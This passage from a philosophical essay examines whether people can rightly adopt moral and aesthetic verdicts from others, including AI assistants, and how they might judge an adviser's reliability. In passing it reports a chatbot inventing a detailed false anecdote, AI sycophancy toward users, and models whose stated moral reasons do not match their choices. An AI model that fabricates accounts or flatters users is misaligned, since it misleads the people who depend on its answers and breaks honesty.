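Budd offers a different explanation, that a person can't like or admire a work's grace until she is acquainted with the work. If so, Harry's belief may be perfectly rational but unable to support admiration by itself. Whiting finds this puzzling, since believing that something is good seems to be exactly what should support admiring it. Enoch's account of moral emotions suggests an answer. Admiration for a painting, like guilt, may respond to particulars, here the things that make the painting good. Someone could then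 know that a painting is good without yet knowing what in it to admire.

In *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, Wodak (2021) challenges the assumption that approving of something on another person's word is defective. If it isn't, he argues, philosophers should be more optimistic that moral and aesthetic testimony gives people strong reasons to believe and act. Whiting notes that his own argument might also rule out moral knowledge from testimony. If so, Eleanor couldn't know on her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, a claim even Hills doesn't make.

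### Understanding in art and in morals

Hills thinks Evelyn lacks aesthetic understanding, which is a grasp of why a work has or lacks value. In her 2022 paper, she argues that this understanding is essential to aesthetic virtue, which involves responding well to aesthetic reasons in action, feeling and belief. Ideally, one judges a film through one's own understanding of it. Hills allows people to trust testimony provisionally, because this usually leaves them room to develop and use their understanding, whereas full trust does not. Evelyn might watch *Citizen Kane* on the assumption that it is great, look for what makes it so, and be ready to conclude that the editor was wrong.

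This account has an advantage over the acquaintance principle because it also applies to morality. Eleanor and Evelyn each have a verdict they can't explain or extend to new cases. *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem* (Routley, 2024) discusses Hills's work as an example of how philosophers might trace both problems to a wider problem with testimony about what is good.

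But people get the two kinds of understanding in different ways. A friend could explain over the phone that farmed animals suffer, and Eleanor could see from this why eating meat might be wrong. If the editor explained over the phone why a shot in *Citizen Kane* is so powerful, Evelyn would probably have to watch it before she could see that he was right. If so, acquaintance matters in art partly because people need it in order to understand.

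Hopkins also points out that if people need to grasp the reasons for their moral beliefs, moral theory offers some explanations of why. Perhaps moral demands bind people only if they can understand them as laws they give themselves, as Kant thought, or perhaps morality is about being able to justify oneself to others. Neither explanation transfers easily to art, because Evelyn owes nobody a justification for admiring a film. Supporters of such a norm for art have to justify it differently, as C. Thi Nguyen does by appealing to the value of making aesthetic judgments for oneself.

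Optimists can also repeat Chappell's reply to Hills about morality, since Evelyn can believe the editor and still watch the film later and come to understand it. Wallbank and the philosopher Andrew Reisner argue that deferring can encourage people to look further. A visitor with no confidence in her own taste may look at a painting for longer because someone told her it is good.

### An adviser that may have experienced nothing

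Suppose Evelyn asks an AI assistant about *Citizen Kane* instead. The assistant's developer has trained it on thousands of reviews, and perhaps on images from the film, but it may never have experienced anything. Under the acquaintance principle, she may not adopt the assistant's verdict or the editor's, because she hasn't seen the film herself.

Whether the assistant's own lack of experience matters depends on how testimony works. Some philosophers think that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it. On that view, if aesthetic knowledge requires experience and the assistant has none, it cannot pass any on. Others think that a hearer can learn from a source's track record, in which case the assistant only has to be right often enough. People learn the air pressure from a barometer, for example, though it has no experiences. Hopkins mentions that people might similarly infer Helen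 of Troy's beauty from the passions she aroused. An assistant could likewise draw on the film's effect on thousands of viewers.

A model that processes the film's images, rather than only descriptions of it, may register details of lighting and framing that no reviewer mentions. But Sauchelli requires an experience of the right kind, which for visual qualities means a visual experience, and processing an image may not amount to one. Sibley's claim that there are no rules of taste doesn't settle the matter, because a model may learn from examples without applying any rule that a person could state. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that language models can predict aesthetic evaluations better than chance without special training. Sibley would still say that it is crucial to see, hear or feel a work's qualities. Cavedon-Taylor,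 in *Reasoned and Unreasoned Judgment*, is more favourable to such models, since he argues that people can also reach aesthetic judgments by inference.

On Meskin's account, the question is about evidence. An assistant has no social standing to protect by praising difficult films, but it may have learned to imitate reviewers who praise them for that reason. Wallbank's doubt applies to the assistant as much as to any critic, because Evelyn can check its judgment only against her own taste.

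The assistant's experience matters much less when it gives reasons that Evelyn or Harry can check. Whiting describes a line in the Rembrandt that sweeps from the angel's billowing sleeve, along the blade of the knife, to the bright skin of Isaac's neck. An assistant could describe this line to Harry even if it had only read about it, and he could then look at a reproduction to see whether the line makes the picture more dramatic. Hopkins reports a traditional view that good critics get people to see a work's qualities for themselves rather than issuing verdicts for them to accept. Harry would be judging the picture by the reasons he was given, although judging art requires looking as well as thinking.

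### Reporting what critics think

If an assistant tells Evelyn that critics regard *Citizen Kane* as one of the greatest films ever made, it is reporting a fact it can learn from reviews, and no pessimist objects to her taking its word. If it tells her that the film *is* one of the greatest ever made, it is making a judgment.

In ordinary speech, people often blur the difference between giving their own aesthetic judgment and reporting other people's. Someone who says that Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman in the ancient world is probably reporting her reputation, since he can't have compared her with all the others. But when someone calls a film great, listeners usually assume he has seen it. Hopkins notes that praising an unseen film no longer sounds odd if the speaker begins with "According to a friend of mine". Adding "but I haven't seen it" afterwards only makes the claim sound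 stranger. An assistant that calls a film haunting may therefore give the impression that the film haunted it, which it could avoid by saying that many reviewers found the film haunting.

Evelyn may then infer from the critics' agreement that the film is great. In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson sees a tension between rejecting aesthetic testimony and holding the common view that lasting admiration is the surest test of a work's value. If the reputation of *Citizen Kane* since its release in 1941 is good evidence that it is great, it is hard to see why Evelyn shouldn't use a reliable report of that reputation as evidence too. Whiting can let her conclude that the film is probably great, and Hopkins can let her use the report to decide what to watch. Kant would not accept even this, since he denied that other people's pleasure could ever be grounds for an aesthetic judgment.

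Someone who asks about her unpublished poem can't get a report of this kind, because no critic has read it. The assistant has to predict how readers would respond or give its own verdict. The writer knows every line, so she meets the acquaintance requirement, but she may be too fond of the poem to judge it fairly, just as Susan makes excuses for her friends. If she can't decide whether it is good, under Hopkins's norm she should remain undecided, however reliable the assistant is. If a magazine's deadline is tonight, the norm may no longer apply, and she could use the assistant's verdict to decide whether to submit the poem without adopting that verdict as her own opinion.

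## Autonomy and authenticity in matters of taste

Hopkins stops short of defending a norm against borrowing aesthetic judgments. Anyone who does defend one has to explain two habits that seem to conflict. After Evelyn has seen *Citizen Kane*, she rewatches the ending to check a detail, argues with friends about whether the film is cold, and changes her mind when one of them points out something she missed. She behaves as if there were a right answer. The surest way to get it would be to ask the editor of *Sight and Sound* and believe him, but she is unwilling to do that, even though she takes whatever pills her doctor prescribes.

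One solution is to deny that there is a right answer. The philosopher Cain Todd, developing an idea from Kant, suggests that aesthetic judgments express attitudes, and that people voice them as if they were truths because they want others to share those attitudes. Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, accepts that aesthetic judgments can be correct, but argues that people look at art for the sake of judging it rather than to arrive at correct judgments. Judging includes noticing details, trying out interpretations and going back to look again.

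### The taxi to the finish line

Nguyen compares this activity to playing a game. He and his spouse both try to win when they play board games, but neither reads strategy guides in private, because the contest would be dull if one of them became much better. Nguyen calls this striving play, in which a player adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. In achievement play, she plays for the win itself or for what it brings her. A marathon runner tries to reach the finish line, but taking a taxi there would miss the point of running. Nguyen thinks that someone who adopts a critic's verdict makes the same mistake, even if she knows the verdict is correct, because she has skipped the activity that made it worth seeking.

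Nguyen argues that trying to make correct judgments keeps a viewer's attention on the work, even if correct judgments aren't the point. A viewer who didn't care about being right could stop at the first interpretation that pleased her. Nguyen compares this to rock climbing, where the rule against pulling on the safety rope forces climbers to study each rock face. If they pulled on the rope, they would make much the same movements on every cliff.

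This account explains what is wrong in a case that satisfies the acquaintance principle. Brandon goes round every museum with an audio guide. He looks where it tells him to look, and accepts its judgments only once he can see for himself what it describes. But he never looks for anything else or forms a view without it. Kate thinks hard about every film she sees, but also calls films she hasn't seen clever or boring based on the director's or the studio's other work. Nguyen would trust Brandon's judgment of a van Gogh over Kate's judgment of an unseen film, but he thinks Kate has a much richer aesthetic life.

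Nguyen can also explain why a friend's opinion may be a reason to doubt your own judgment but not to replace it. If he finds a rap album dull and a musically sensitive friend calls it revolutionary, he has a reason to listen again, but he shouldn't simply adopt her view. He argues that doubting his judgment leads him back to the music, whereas deferring to her would end his listening. He thinks it would be equally wrong to settle an argument about the anime film *Paprika* by pointing out that 83% of the critics on a review site liked it.

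He doesn't extend the argument to morality. He would be relieved if philosophers produced a convincing book that settled the major moral questions, and he would teach it to his students. But he would be sad if literary scholars settled every question about James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and he wouldn't want to read the result. This distinction seems right about Leila, who asks what she owes her father because he needs her to decide well, and the pleasure of working out the answer is a weak reason to risk getting it wrong.

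### Whether appreciation needs a rule against shortcuts

In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen (2023) argues that people could rely on aesthetic testimony but have adopted social norms against it, much as climbers rule out certain aids. In a reply, the philosopher Stacie Friend agrees that the purpose of the practice is appreciation, but denies that people need to reverse the usual order of means and ends, as players do in a game, to pursue appreciation.

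Her criticism is serious. A race needs a rule against taxis because a taxi can take a runner to the finish line. But accepting the editor's verdict on *Citizen Kane* can't make Evelyn appreciate the film, so she needs no rule against accepting it. This supports the optimists' reply that she can believe the editor and still watch the film.

In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*, Riggle asks why accepting a verdict should end anyone's engagement with a work. Someone who believes a friend's claim that an album is wonderful normally wants to hear it, and can then talk about it with the friend. So the value of engagement seems to support a rule that permits adopting other people's beliefs as much as one that forbids it. Nguyen can reply that it depends on how people use testimony, since he has no objection to reading critics and then watching *Paprika* again. But then his case against deference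 depends partly on what people tend to do once they have a verdict.

### Taste as part of a person

Riggle thinks Nguyen undervalues aesthetic beliefs themselves. Someone who loves Impressionist painting or the rap group A Tribe Called Quest would be deeply troubled to wake up without that conviction. Riggle thinks knowing what one loves is good in the way self-knowledge is, whatever activities it leads to. A person who took her aesthetic beliefs from others would lose this good, even if she had many enjoyable conversations in the process.

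Other philosophers connect taste with personality. Jerrold Levinson asks what would happen to people's individuality if they all learned to share the taste of the best critics. They would like much the same things, and each might lose an aesthetic personality that she had reason to value. Felix Bräuer attributes the unease about aesthetic testimony to an ideal of authenticity, according to which a person's aesthetic beliefs should express her own sensibility.

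Riggle adds that taste is social. People share songs, cook for each other, copy each other's clothes and argue about films, and they can offer each other more if they have tastes of their own. He thinks this practice depends on two abilities: choosing what to value when many things are worth valuing, and being open to whatever is good in one's surroundings. Brandon hardly uses the first, and uses the second only where the guide directs him. Riggle has a similar worry about digital platforms that make people's aesthetic choices for them, because the companies that run them want to keep people using them.

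The ideal of authenticity is easier to defend in matters of taste than in morality. Leila's father may suffer if she insists on deciding for herself, whereas nobody suffers if Evelyn loves a bad film. Still, the ideal gives Evelyn little reason not to ask an AI for its opinion. Many people first listened to the music they love because someone told them it was good, and their love of it is no less their own. Relying on someone else's opinion threatens authenticity only if the person never goes on to form their own.

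### Deference for beginners

How much a person may defer seems to depend on how far her taste has developed. Madeleine Ransom argues that an aesthetic judgment has to rest on one's own responses, but that aesthetic beliefs and knowledge need not. On her view, a newcomer to jazz can know that an album is excellent because a musician told her, even though she hasn't yet judged it herself. Ransom and Lord both allow beginners to defer while they are learning, and Nguyen thinks audio guides are a fine place to start.

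Nguyen's own history with food shows what a beginner can gain. He used to live on frozen dinners and fast food, and liked anything crunchy and salty. Then he travelled with a friend who knew much more about food, and his taste changed. Back in his small town, he enjoyed fewer of the available meals, but he thinks his aesthetic life improved. He could hardly have chosen this change based on his old preferences.

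The developmental view is vague about when a beginner should stop deferring. The right time may differ between art forms, since Evelyn may be an experienced judge of films and a novice with ceramics. A teacher can notice that a student is ready and ask for her opinion first, whereas an assistant that only answers questions leaves the student to notice this herself.

### Fileva's case for deferring to better judges

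In *My Delicate Taste*, Fileva (2023) defends deference with an example from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*. Miss Beevor, a violin teacher with little talent, is convinced that her pupil Cordelia is a musical genius. Hans Fechter, a famous teacher, hears Cordelia play and is appalled. Fileva thinks a reasonable person in Miss Beevor's place would conclude that Cordelia is no genius because Fechter says so and is better qualified to judge. Some pessimists think Miss Beevor should instead keep her opinion until she can hear the faults for herself.

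Fileva is optimistic only about deferring to better judges. People can take almost anyone's word that it is raining, but to defer about violin playing, they need a reason to think that the other person judges it better than they do. Hopkins thinks that once people have seen a film, a friend's praise should not affect their judgment of it. Fileva agrees unless the friend is a more qualified critic. She also denies that aesthetic beliefs must rest on feeling. A reader can judge that Virginia Woolf's novels are better than Joseph Conrad's while enjoying only Conrad's. Anyone who doesn't know what came before a work should defer about whether it is original.

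If the arguments for pessimism fail, its appeal needs another explanation. Fileva's is that deferring is often against people's interests. Most of the time, people want to find and enjoy things they like, and to think well of their own taste. If Evelyn accepts that her favourite thriller is worthless, she may enjoy it less and gain nothing in return. She may even start to think of herself as someone who loves Ingmar Bergman's films, while still watching popular television. So she may be wise not to defer, but she would do nothing wrong if she did. *My Delicate Taste* adds that refusing to defer may protect people from snobbery, though snobs also refuse when they think deferring would lower their status.

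Fileva also argues that Nguyen's comparison with puzzles fails after the person has judged. Someone who has finished a crossword gives up a wrong answer when she sees the solution, but people often stick to their opinion of a film after learning that better judges disagree. Fileva concludes that they often aren't aiming at the truth. Nguyen values the poet Tu Fu because he finds something new at every reading, so he could reply that the best works have no final solution. That reply explains why a viewer should keep looking, but not why she should remain confident in the meantime.

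Brandon is a harder case for Fileva. He may enjoy his museum visits, he thinks of himself as an art lover, and his judgments are mostly right, so deferring seems to serve all the interests she lists. Yet something seems to be missing, and Nguyen and Riggle describe it better than she does. But neither gives Miss Beevor a good reason to ignore Fechter when Cordelia's career is at stake.

### Choosing on someone else's word

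Nguyen's earlier paper, *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony* (2017), describes several choices based on aesthetic testimony. A parent hears nothing worthwhile in rap, but pays for a child's rap classes because a professor of music theory says it is a complex and valuable form. A museum director buys a painting by J. M. W. Turner that leaves him cold, because artists and historians he trusts agree that it is beautiful. Both choices seem reasonable. But it seems ridiculous for a rich man who has given up hope of seeing the same Turner's beauty to hang it in his bedroom for the rest of his life on the experts' word.

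Relying on someone else's word can be a problem for choices as well as judgments, as when a person picks a picture for a bedroom. Nguyen distinguishes between a person finding something beautiful and the thing meriting that response. Experts can tell the museum director that the Turner merits admiration, which is what he needs to know. But the rich man needs a picture that he himself finds beautiful, and experts can't tell him whether he will. Nguyen's partner is sure that Bergman's films are valuable, but she responds only to works that are at least a little funny. On Nguyen's view, she can accept that the films merit admiration without claiming to find them beautiful.

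Budd would say that the director knows the painting is beautiful but can't appreciate it. Nguyen argues against Budd but admits that his own argument rests on delicate intuitions, and the two could still agree about where to hang the painting.

### Four requests to an assistant

Suppose Evelyn asks an AI assistant which film to watch tonight, which print to hang at home, whether *Ulysses* is a great novel, and whether a poem she has written is good. Applied to her questions, the positions would permit roughly the following:

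| Request | Nguyen | Riggle | Ransom and Lord | Fileva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Follow the advice, then judge the film herself | Follow it, but not every night | Follow it, especially as a beginner | Follow it if she will probably enjoy the film |
| Print | Take suggestions, but hang one she finds beautiful | Take suggestions, but make the choice her own | Take suggestions and learn from them | Hang what she enjoys |
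| Famous novel | Believe that it merits admiration, but read it before judging | Treat the answer as an invitation to read | Believe it, without counting this as her own judgment | Believe it if the source is a better judge |
| Own poem | Use the criticism to reread the poem | Use it, but keep her own sensibility | Rely on the verdict while she learns to see why | Believe it if the source is a better judge |

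They agree most about the film, because the assistant only has to predict what Evelyn will like. To address Riggle's worry about habit, she could ask it for three films and a sentence on what is unusual about each, then choose one.

When someone chooses a print for herself, the choice depends on her own response to it, so an AI assistant would help her little by telling her that critics admire Turner. It could help more by finding pictures that resemble those she already loves, along with a few that don't. If she were buying prints for a hospital corridor, her own response would matter less, and she could reasonably give more weight to expert opinion.

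The positions differ most if she reads *Ulysses* and is bored. On Fileva's view, she can still believe, on the word of better judges, that it is great, and decide that Joyce is not for her. On the view in Nguyen's earlier paper, she could say that it merits admiration she doesn't feel. Hopkins would have her set aside the experts' opinion once she has read the book. The disagreement makes little practical difference unless she has to decide something for other people, such as whether to put the novel on a school syllabus.

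Authenticity matters more with the poem than with the novel. If Evelyn accepts every change the assistant suggests, she may end up with a better poem that no longer expresses her sensibility. But she shouldn't ignore a better judge if she is about to quit her job to write. She would then be in much the same position as Cordelia, and would need to know whether the assistant judges poems better than she does. If she only wants to know whether to cut the last stanza, she can ask what it adds, then read the poem aloud with and without it.

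## Whether an AI's verdict is testimony and how much weight it deserves

Some philosophers think an AI assistant's verdict would not be testimony, even if it were worded exactly like a person's, because nobody would take responsibility for it. If a poetry editor told Evelyn that her poems were good enough to quit her job for, he would be responsible for that judgment. She could ask which poems he meant, and she would think less of him if she found out that he had only been polite.

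### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to act, and whoever does so takes on responsibility for defending the claim.
2. Only something that others can hold responsible for its actions can take this on.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
4. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs don't give people the reasons for belief that testimony gives.

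The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. In one of his examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run, so he doesn't understand what he has said. The third premise is close to a consensus in writing on the ethics of AI. Sparrow and Flenady support it by arguing that nobody could tell whether a machine felt remorse, since it has no expressive face or body. People who accept the premise for other reasons can still use the overall argument.

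They conclude that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for them. Usually someone already has, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, so people don't notice that they are relying on another person. The person vouching doesn't need to know how the machine works. It may be enough that they have a record of sound judgment and have found the machine reliable after watching it over time. But if the machine turns out to be wrong, they can't escape responsibility by blaming it.

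In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) also deny that today's language models assert anything. On their account, an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and others can sanction it. The outputs of a model that has only learned to predict text lack that function. The outputs of a model that developers have tuned for correctness may have it, but others still can't sanction the model. A person can, however, use an AI system to make an assertion of her own, as Rosa does when she sends Ben the apology her assistant wrote.

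People learn things from instruments, even though instruments assert nothing. Brandom discusses a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. Anyone who knows this can infer from a squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks. A person can observe that the outputs track something and form beliefs on that basis, but she is then responsible for those beliefs. If so, calling the outputs worthless overstates the case, because they can give the user evidence even if no one else answers for it.

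That is still a loss. If a friend gives Leila terrible advice about her father, she can reproach him, and knowing this gives him a reason to be careful. The post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly argues that people should stake their reputation on what they publicly assert. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, warns that mistaking language models for responsible speakers could let developers and the institutions that use the models avoid answering for harm.

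The pessimists' worries, however, don't depend on whether an output is testimony. Howell imagines a future brain scanner that shows what another person thinks about a moral question. Adopting that person's belief would still seem problematic, even though that person told us nothing. Some writers look for a category between witness and instrument. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) proposes "technology-based beliefs", while *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* treats AIs as testifiers only for the purposes of a model. Whichever label we use, Leila defers if the assistant's reply is her reason for believing that she should take her father in.

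### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that a town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Critics of ChatGPT have argued that language models do this all the time, because developers design them to produce convincing text rather than to represent the world.

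Fisher thinks the comparison is broadly right, but she doubts that something without a mind can be indifferent to the truth in the way a politician can. She asks instead whether anything in the process checks that an answer is true before the user sees it. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, though she knew of no such incident. It produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. A month later it replied that there was no record of the event, although other users could still get false stories. Fisher argues that a model is no longer bullshitting if it checks its answers against outside sources, even bad ones.

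This remedy works better for factual questions than for moral ones. An assistant can look up whether a laptop sells for $300 online, but no reference work lists whether it is acceptable for this seller to let her uncle down. The assistant can compare its verdict with its verdicts on similar cases, which tests whether they are consistent but not whether they are right. The reasons it gives may not help either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some of the 13 models it studied gave sophisticated moral justifications that did not match their choices.

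But indifference alone is no reason to ignore a source. A thermometer is useful even though it doesn't care what the temperature is. People want a friend to care about the truth because he will then think carefully about the question and notice if the case is unusual. If training made an assistant's verdicts right as often as the friend's, a user who relied on the assistant would be no more likely to go wrong than one who relied on the friend.

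### Reading a verdict like an instrument

If a thermometer reads correctly in melting ice and boiling water, physics gives good grounds for trusting it at temperatures in between. People can also test an AI model on moral questions where almost everyone agrees, such as whether torturing people for fun is wrong. But nobody has comparable grounds for assuming that a model that gets those cases right will also be right about Leila's father.

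Users can more safely treat a verdict as a sign of what other people think. Because a model is trained on many people's writing, its verdict that Rosa treated Ben unfairly is some evidence that many people would agree. Rosa might find this useful, particularly if she wonders how her colleagues will react. But she asked whether she had wronged Ben, and many people could be mistaken about that.

Sparrow argued in 2021 that people can often rely on experts for theoretical advice, but should rely on ethical advice only when further requirements are met. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* describes this argument and disagrees with it. Even someone who rejects these requirements needs a reason to think the assistant's verdicts are usually right.

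### The track-record problem

A user can check how often an adviser has been right only if she knows the right answers herself, in which case she seems not to need an adviser. Some philosophers conclude that people can't identify moral experts even if such experts exist.

Howell thinks the problem is less serious than it looks. A person who judges well about some values can test an adviser on those and then defer to it on others. She can also take other people's word that the adviser is reliable. People trust scientists because of their academic positions and publications, and they also take the reputation of the universities and journals on trust. In the most advanced areas of science, only a few specialists can assess one another's records, yet nobody thinks it wrong for outsiders to defer to them. People also usually believe a source without first establishing that it is reliable, as when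 they ask a stranger for directions. If they had to check every source using another source, they would never finish.

These replies are weaker when the adviser is an AI. A traveller knows that most strangers know their own streets and have no reason to lie, but most users know much less about how an assistant reaches a moral verdict. They can rely on someone else's word that it is reliable only if somebody has tested it properly, and the philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors doubt that proper tests exist. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that language models have essentially memorised the internet, including the moral test questions that experts have devised and the commentary on the answers. A high score on those questions is therefore weak evidence of moral competence.

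A user could write her own questions instead. Suppose the laptop seller asks an adviser a hundred yes-or-no questions, that she is right about 70% of the time, and that her errors are independent of the adviser's. They will agree on about 64 questions if the adviser is right 85% of the time and about 58 if the adviser is no better than she is, a difference that chance could easily produce. An assistant that always told her what she wanted to hear would agree with her on all hundred and look like the best adviser. AI systems tend to agree with or flatter their users, a fault known as sycophancy, so she should ask without revealing her own opinion.

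She would learn more about the advisers from questions she finds easy. If she is right about 95% of those, and the advisers do as well on them as on other questions, she will agree with the better adviser on about 82% and with the weaker one on 68%. This supports Howell's suggestion that people test advisers on what they know, although she needs the least help with those questions.

Enoch came to trust his colleague Alon's judgments about wars because he repeatedly found that he eventually agreed with them. A user could test an assistant in a similar way by writing down her own view and the assistant's, then reconsidering both when she is calmer. If she came to agree with the assistant, this would be good evidence only if something other than its persuasiveness had changed her mind. Another proposal is to check whether people's lives go better after they take the advice, which anyone can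 judge without much moral skill. But an adviser who told Leila to leave everything to her brother might make her life much better and still be wrong.

### Why a proof is different

In mathematics, people can sometimes accept an AI's answer without knowing its track record. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, verifies that each line follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier lines. Someone who can't follow the proof can still know that the theorem is true without trusting the AI, as long as she trusts the checker and is sure that the formal statement matches what she meant. Even a system that failed 99 times out of 100 would be useful, because the checker would reject the failures.

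A program can check the logic of a moral argument in the same way. Suppose the seller believes that she must keep any promise that someone has relied on, and that her uncle has relied on hers. The program could confirm that, given these beliefs, she must sell him the laptop. It couldn't confirm that she must keep such promises, or that her uncle's decision to stop looking for another laptop counts as relying on her promise. So a checker could help a user apply the values she already has, but not decide which values to have.

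### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A user with good grounds for thinking an adviser reliable must still decide what to do with her own reasons. According to pre-emption, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the adviser's verdict should replace her own reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the case for treating some AI systems this way and then argues against it.

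The case for pre-emption is that if an adviser is reliably more accurate than the user, any compromise between their judgments is likely to make her less accurate than following the adviser would. If the seller always follows an adviser who is right 85% of the time, she will be right just as often. If she overrules the adviser in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right about 78% of the time.

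Lange prefers a total evidence account, on which the seller adds the verdict to her own reasons. In a simple yes-or-no case, she may reach the same answer on either view but with different degrees of confidence. Under pre-emption, she would be 85% confident in the adviser's answer whatever she had thought herself. If she also counts her own judgment as evidence, she would be 93% confident when they agree and 71% confident when they disagree, as calculated earlier. So if she thinks she should keep her promise and the adviser says she may break it, she has to allow for a 29% chance that breaking it would wrong her uncle, rather than 15%.

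Lange's main objection to pre-emption is that an authority may overlook something the user knows. He thinks the danger is greater with AI, because a system's impressive record may lead people to assume that it has considered everything. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which can alert a listener, but he thinks AI systems don't show such clear signs of failure. If the system gives only a verdict, a user who discards her own reasons is left with no reasons for the judgment.

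On Lange's account, she should defer to a system of proven reliability unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

These conditions may be exceptions for a well-tested system that reads medical scans, but they are closer to the norm for moral questions. It is unclear how anyone could validate an assistant's judgments about what people owe parents who neglected them. Thoughtful people disagree about that question, and Leila may have described her father in a single paragraph. Lange thinks few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities, even in technical fields. His account therefore gives Leila little reason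 to defer outright, though she may still give the verdict some weight.

If an AI assistant advises a woman to take in her father, she can tell it what it missed, such as that the two of them have never got through a weekend without a quarrel, and ask again. If it changes its verdict, the quarrels may have been important, or it may be giving way to her. If it explains why she should take him in despite the quarrels, its advice already allows for them, so she shouldn't count them again as a reason against it.

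### Why a pessimist may have to become less sure

A pessimist might think she can ignore all this, because moral beliefs shouldn't rest on someone else's word. Hills drew a similar conclusion about disagreement in 2010. She argued that people who revise a moral belief because someone disagrees with it are not responding to the right reasons, since disagreement alone can't explain why the belief is false.

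Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, replies that deference is only one of several ways to respond to disagreement. Suppose Leila has decided that it is acceptable to put her father in a home, and an adviser she has good reason to trust says that she should take him in. She would be deferring if she adopted the adviser's view because the adviser holds it, but not if she only became less sure of her own view or suspended judgment.

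Fritz imagines two people, Ephraim and Wanda, who form all their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons. Wanda also becomes slightly less confident when she learns that most people who have considered a question for longer disagree with her. She still holds her belief and can explain it and apply it to new cases as well as Ephraim can, so her humility hasn't reduced her understanding. If she suspends judgment, she temporarily loses her understanding, because nobody can understand why something is true without believing it. But the same happens when people suspend judgment to work through a difficult argument, and pessimists don't object to that. Anyone who wants moral understanding should also want to avoid false beliefs that she only seems to understand, and disagreement can be evidence that she has one.

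Howell's worry about beliefs that are disconnected from a person's character doesn't justify ignoring disagreement either, since Leila forms no new belief if she only becomes less sure.

Fritz accepts that pessimists could ignore disagreement if they never had good reason to think anyone else reliable about morality. He finds that implausible when the others are people, given cases like Enoch's colleague, but it is more plausible when they are AI assistants. If Leila has no good evidence that an assistant is reliable, she need not lose confidence when it disagrees with her, and by the same standard she shouldn't gain any when it agrees.

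A reliable adviser can change a person's confidence a lot. If the laptop seller is 70% confident that she may sell to the internet buyer, and the adviser who is right 85% of the time disagrees, her confidence should fall to 29%. Fritz suggests that the rules for outright belief may be stricter than the rules for confidence, particularly in morality, so a pessimist could be 71% confident that the promise binds her without believing it outright. But she still has to give her uncle an answer, and since she would gain only $100 by breaking her word, she should sell him the laptop, just as she would if she had deferred.

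## How reliable AI assistants are on moral and aesthetic questions

The laptop seller could work out how far to trust her adviser only because the example assumed that the adviser was right 85% of the time. Nobody can measure that figure for a real assistant, since thoughtful people disagree about many of the questions users ask it. Researchers can measure other things that bear on it:

| Measure | A test using the seller's question | What a good result leaves open |
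|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people or experts | Compare the verdict with those of 1,000 people or 10 ethicists | Whether those people are right |
| Perceived quality | Have readers rate the advice without knowing who wrote it | Whether they are rating the judgment or the prose |
| Consistency | Mention the internet buyer before the uncle, or ask again tomorrow | Whether the model is consistently wrong |
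| Sensitivity to relevant features | Add that the uncle has already given away his old computer | Whether the model gives this fact the right weight |
| Quality of reasoning | Check that the answer considers trust as well as money, and that its conclusion follows | Whether the stated reasons led to the verdict |

Bad results are often easier to interpret than good ones. For example, if an assistant gives incompatible verdicts on the same question, at least one is wrong, whatever the right answer is.

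*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 studies of moral competence in language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer. Only 28 tested consistency, and 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable rather than whether they matched. Just three tested whether a model can detect that it needs more information. Leila needs an adviser with this ability because she described her father in a single paragraph, and a good friend would ask her questions before answering.

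### Agreement with people and ratings by readers

Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations, including GPT-4o's, with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. A user could therefore learn from such a model which of two acts most people would think is worse, but not how bad they would think either act is.

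*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that language models tend to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. Even predicting people's opinions perfectly would not show good judgment. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would repeat all their common mistakes.

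AI does better in studies of perceived quality. Danica Dillion and her colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*).

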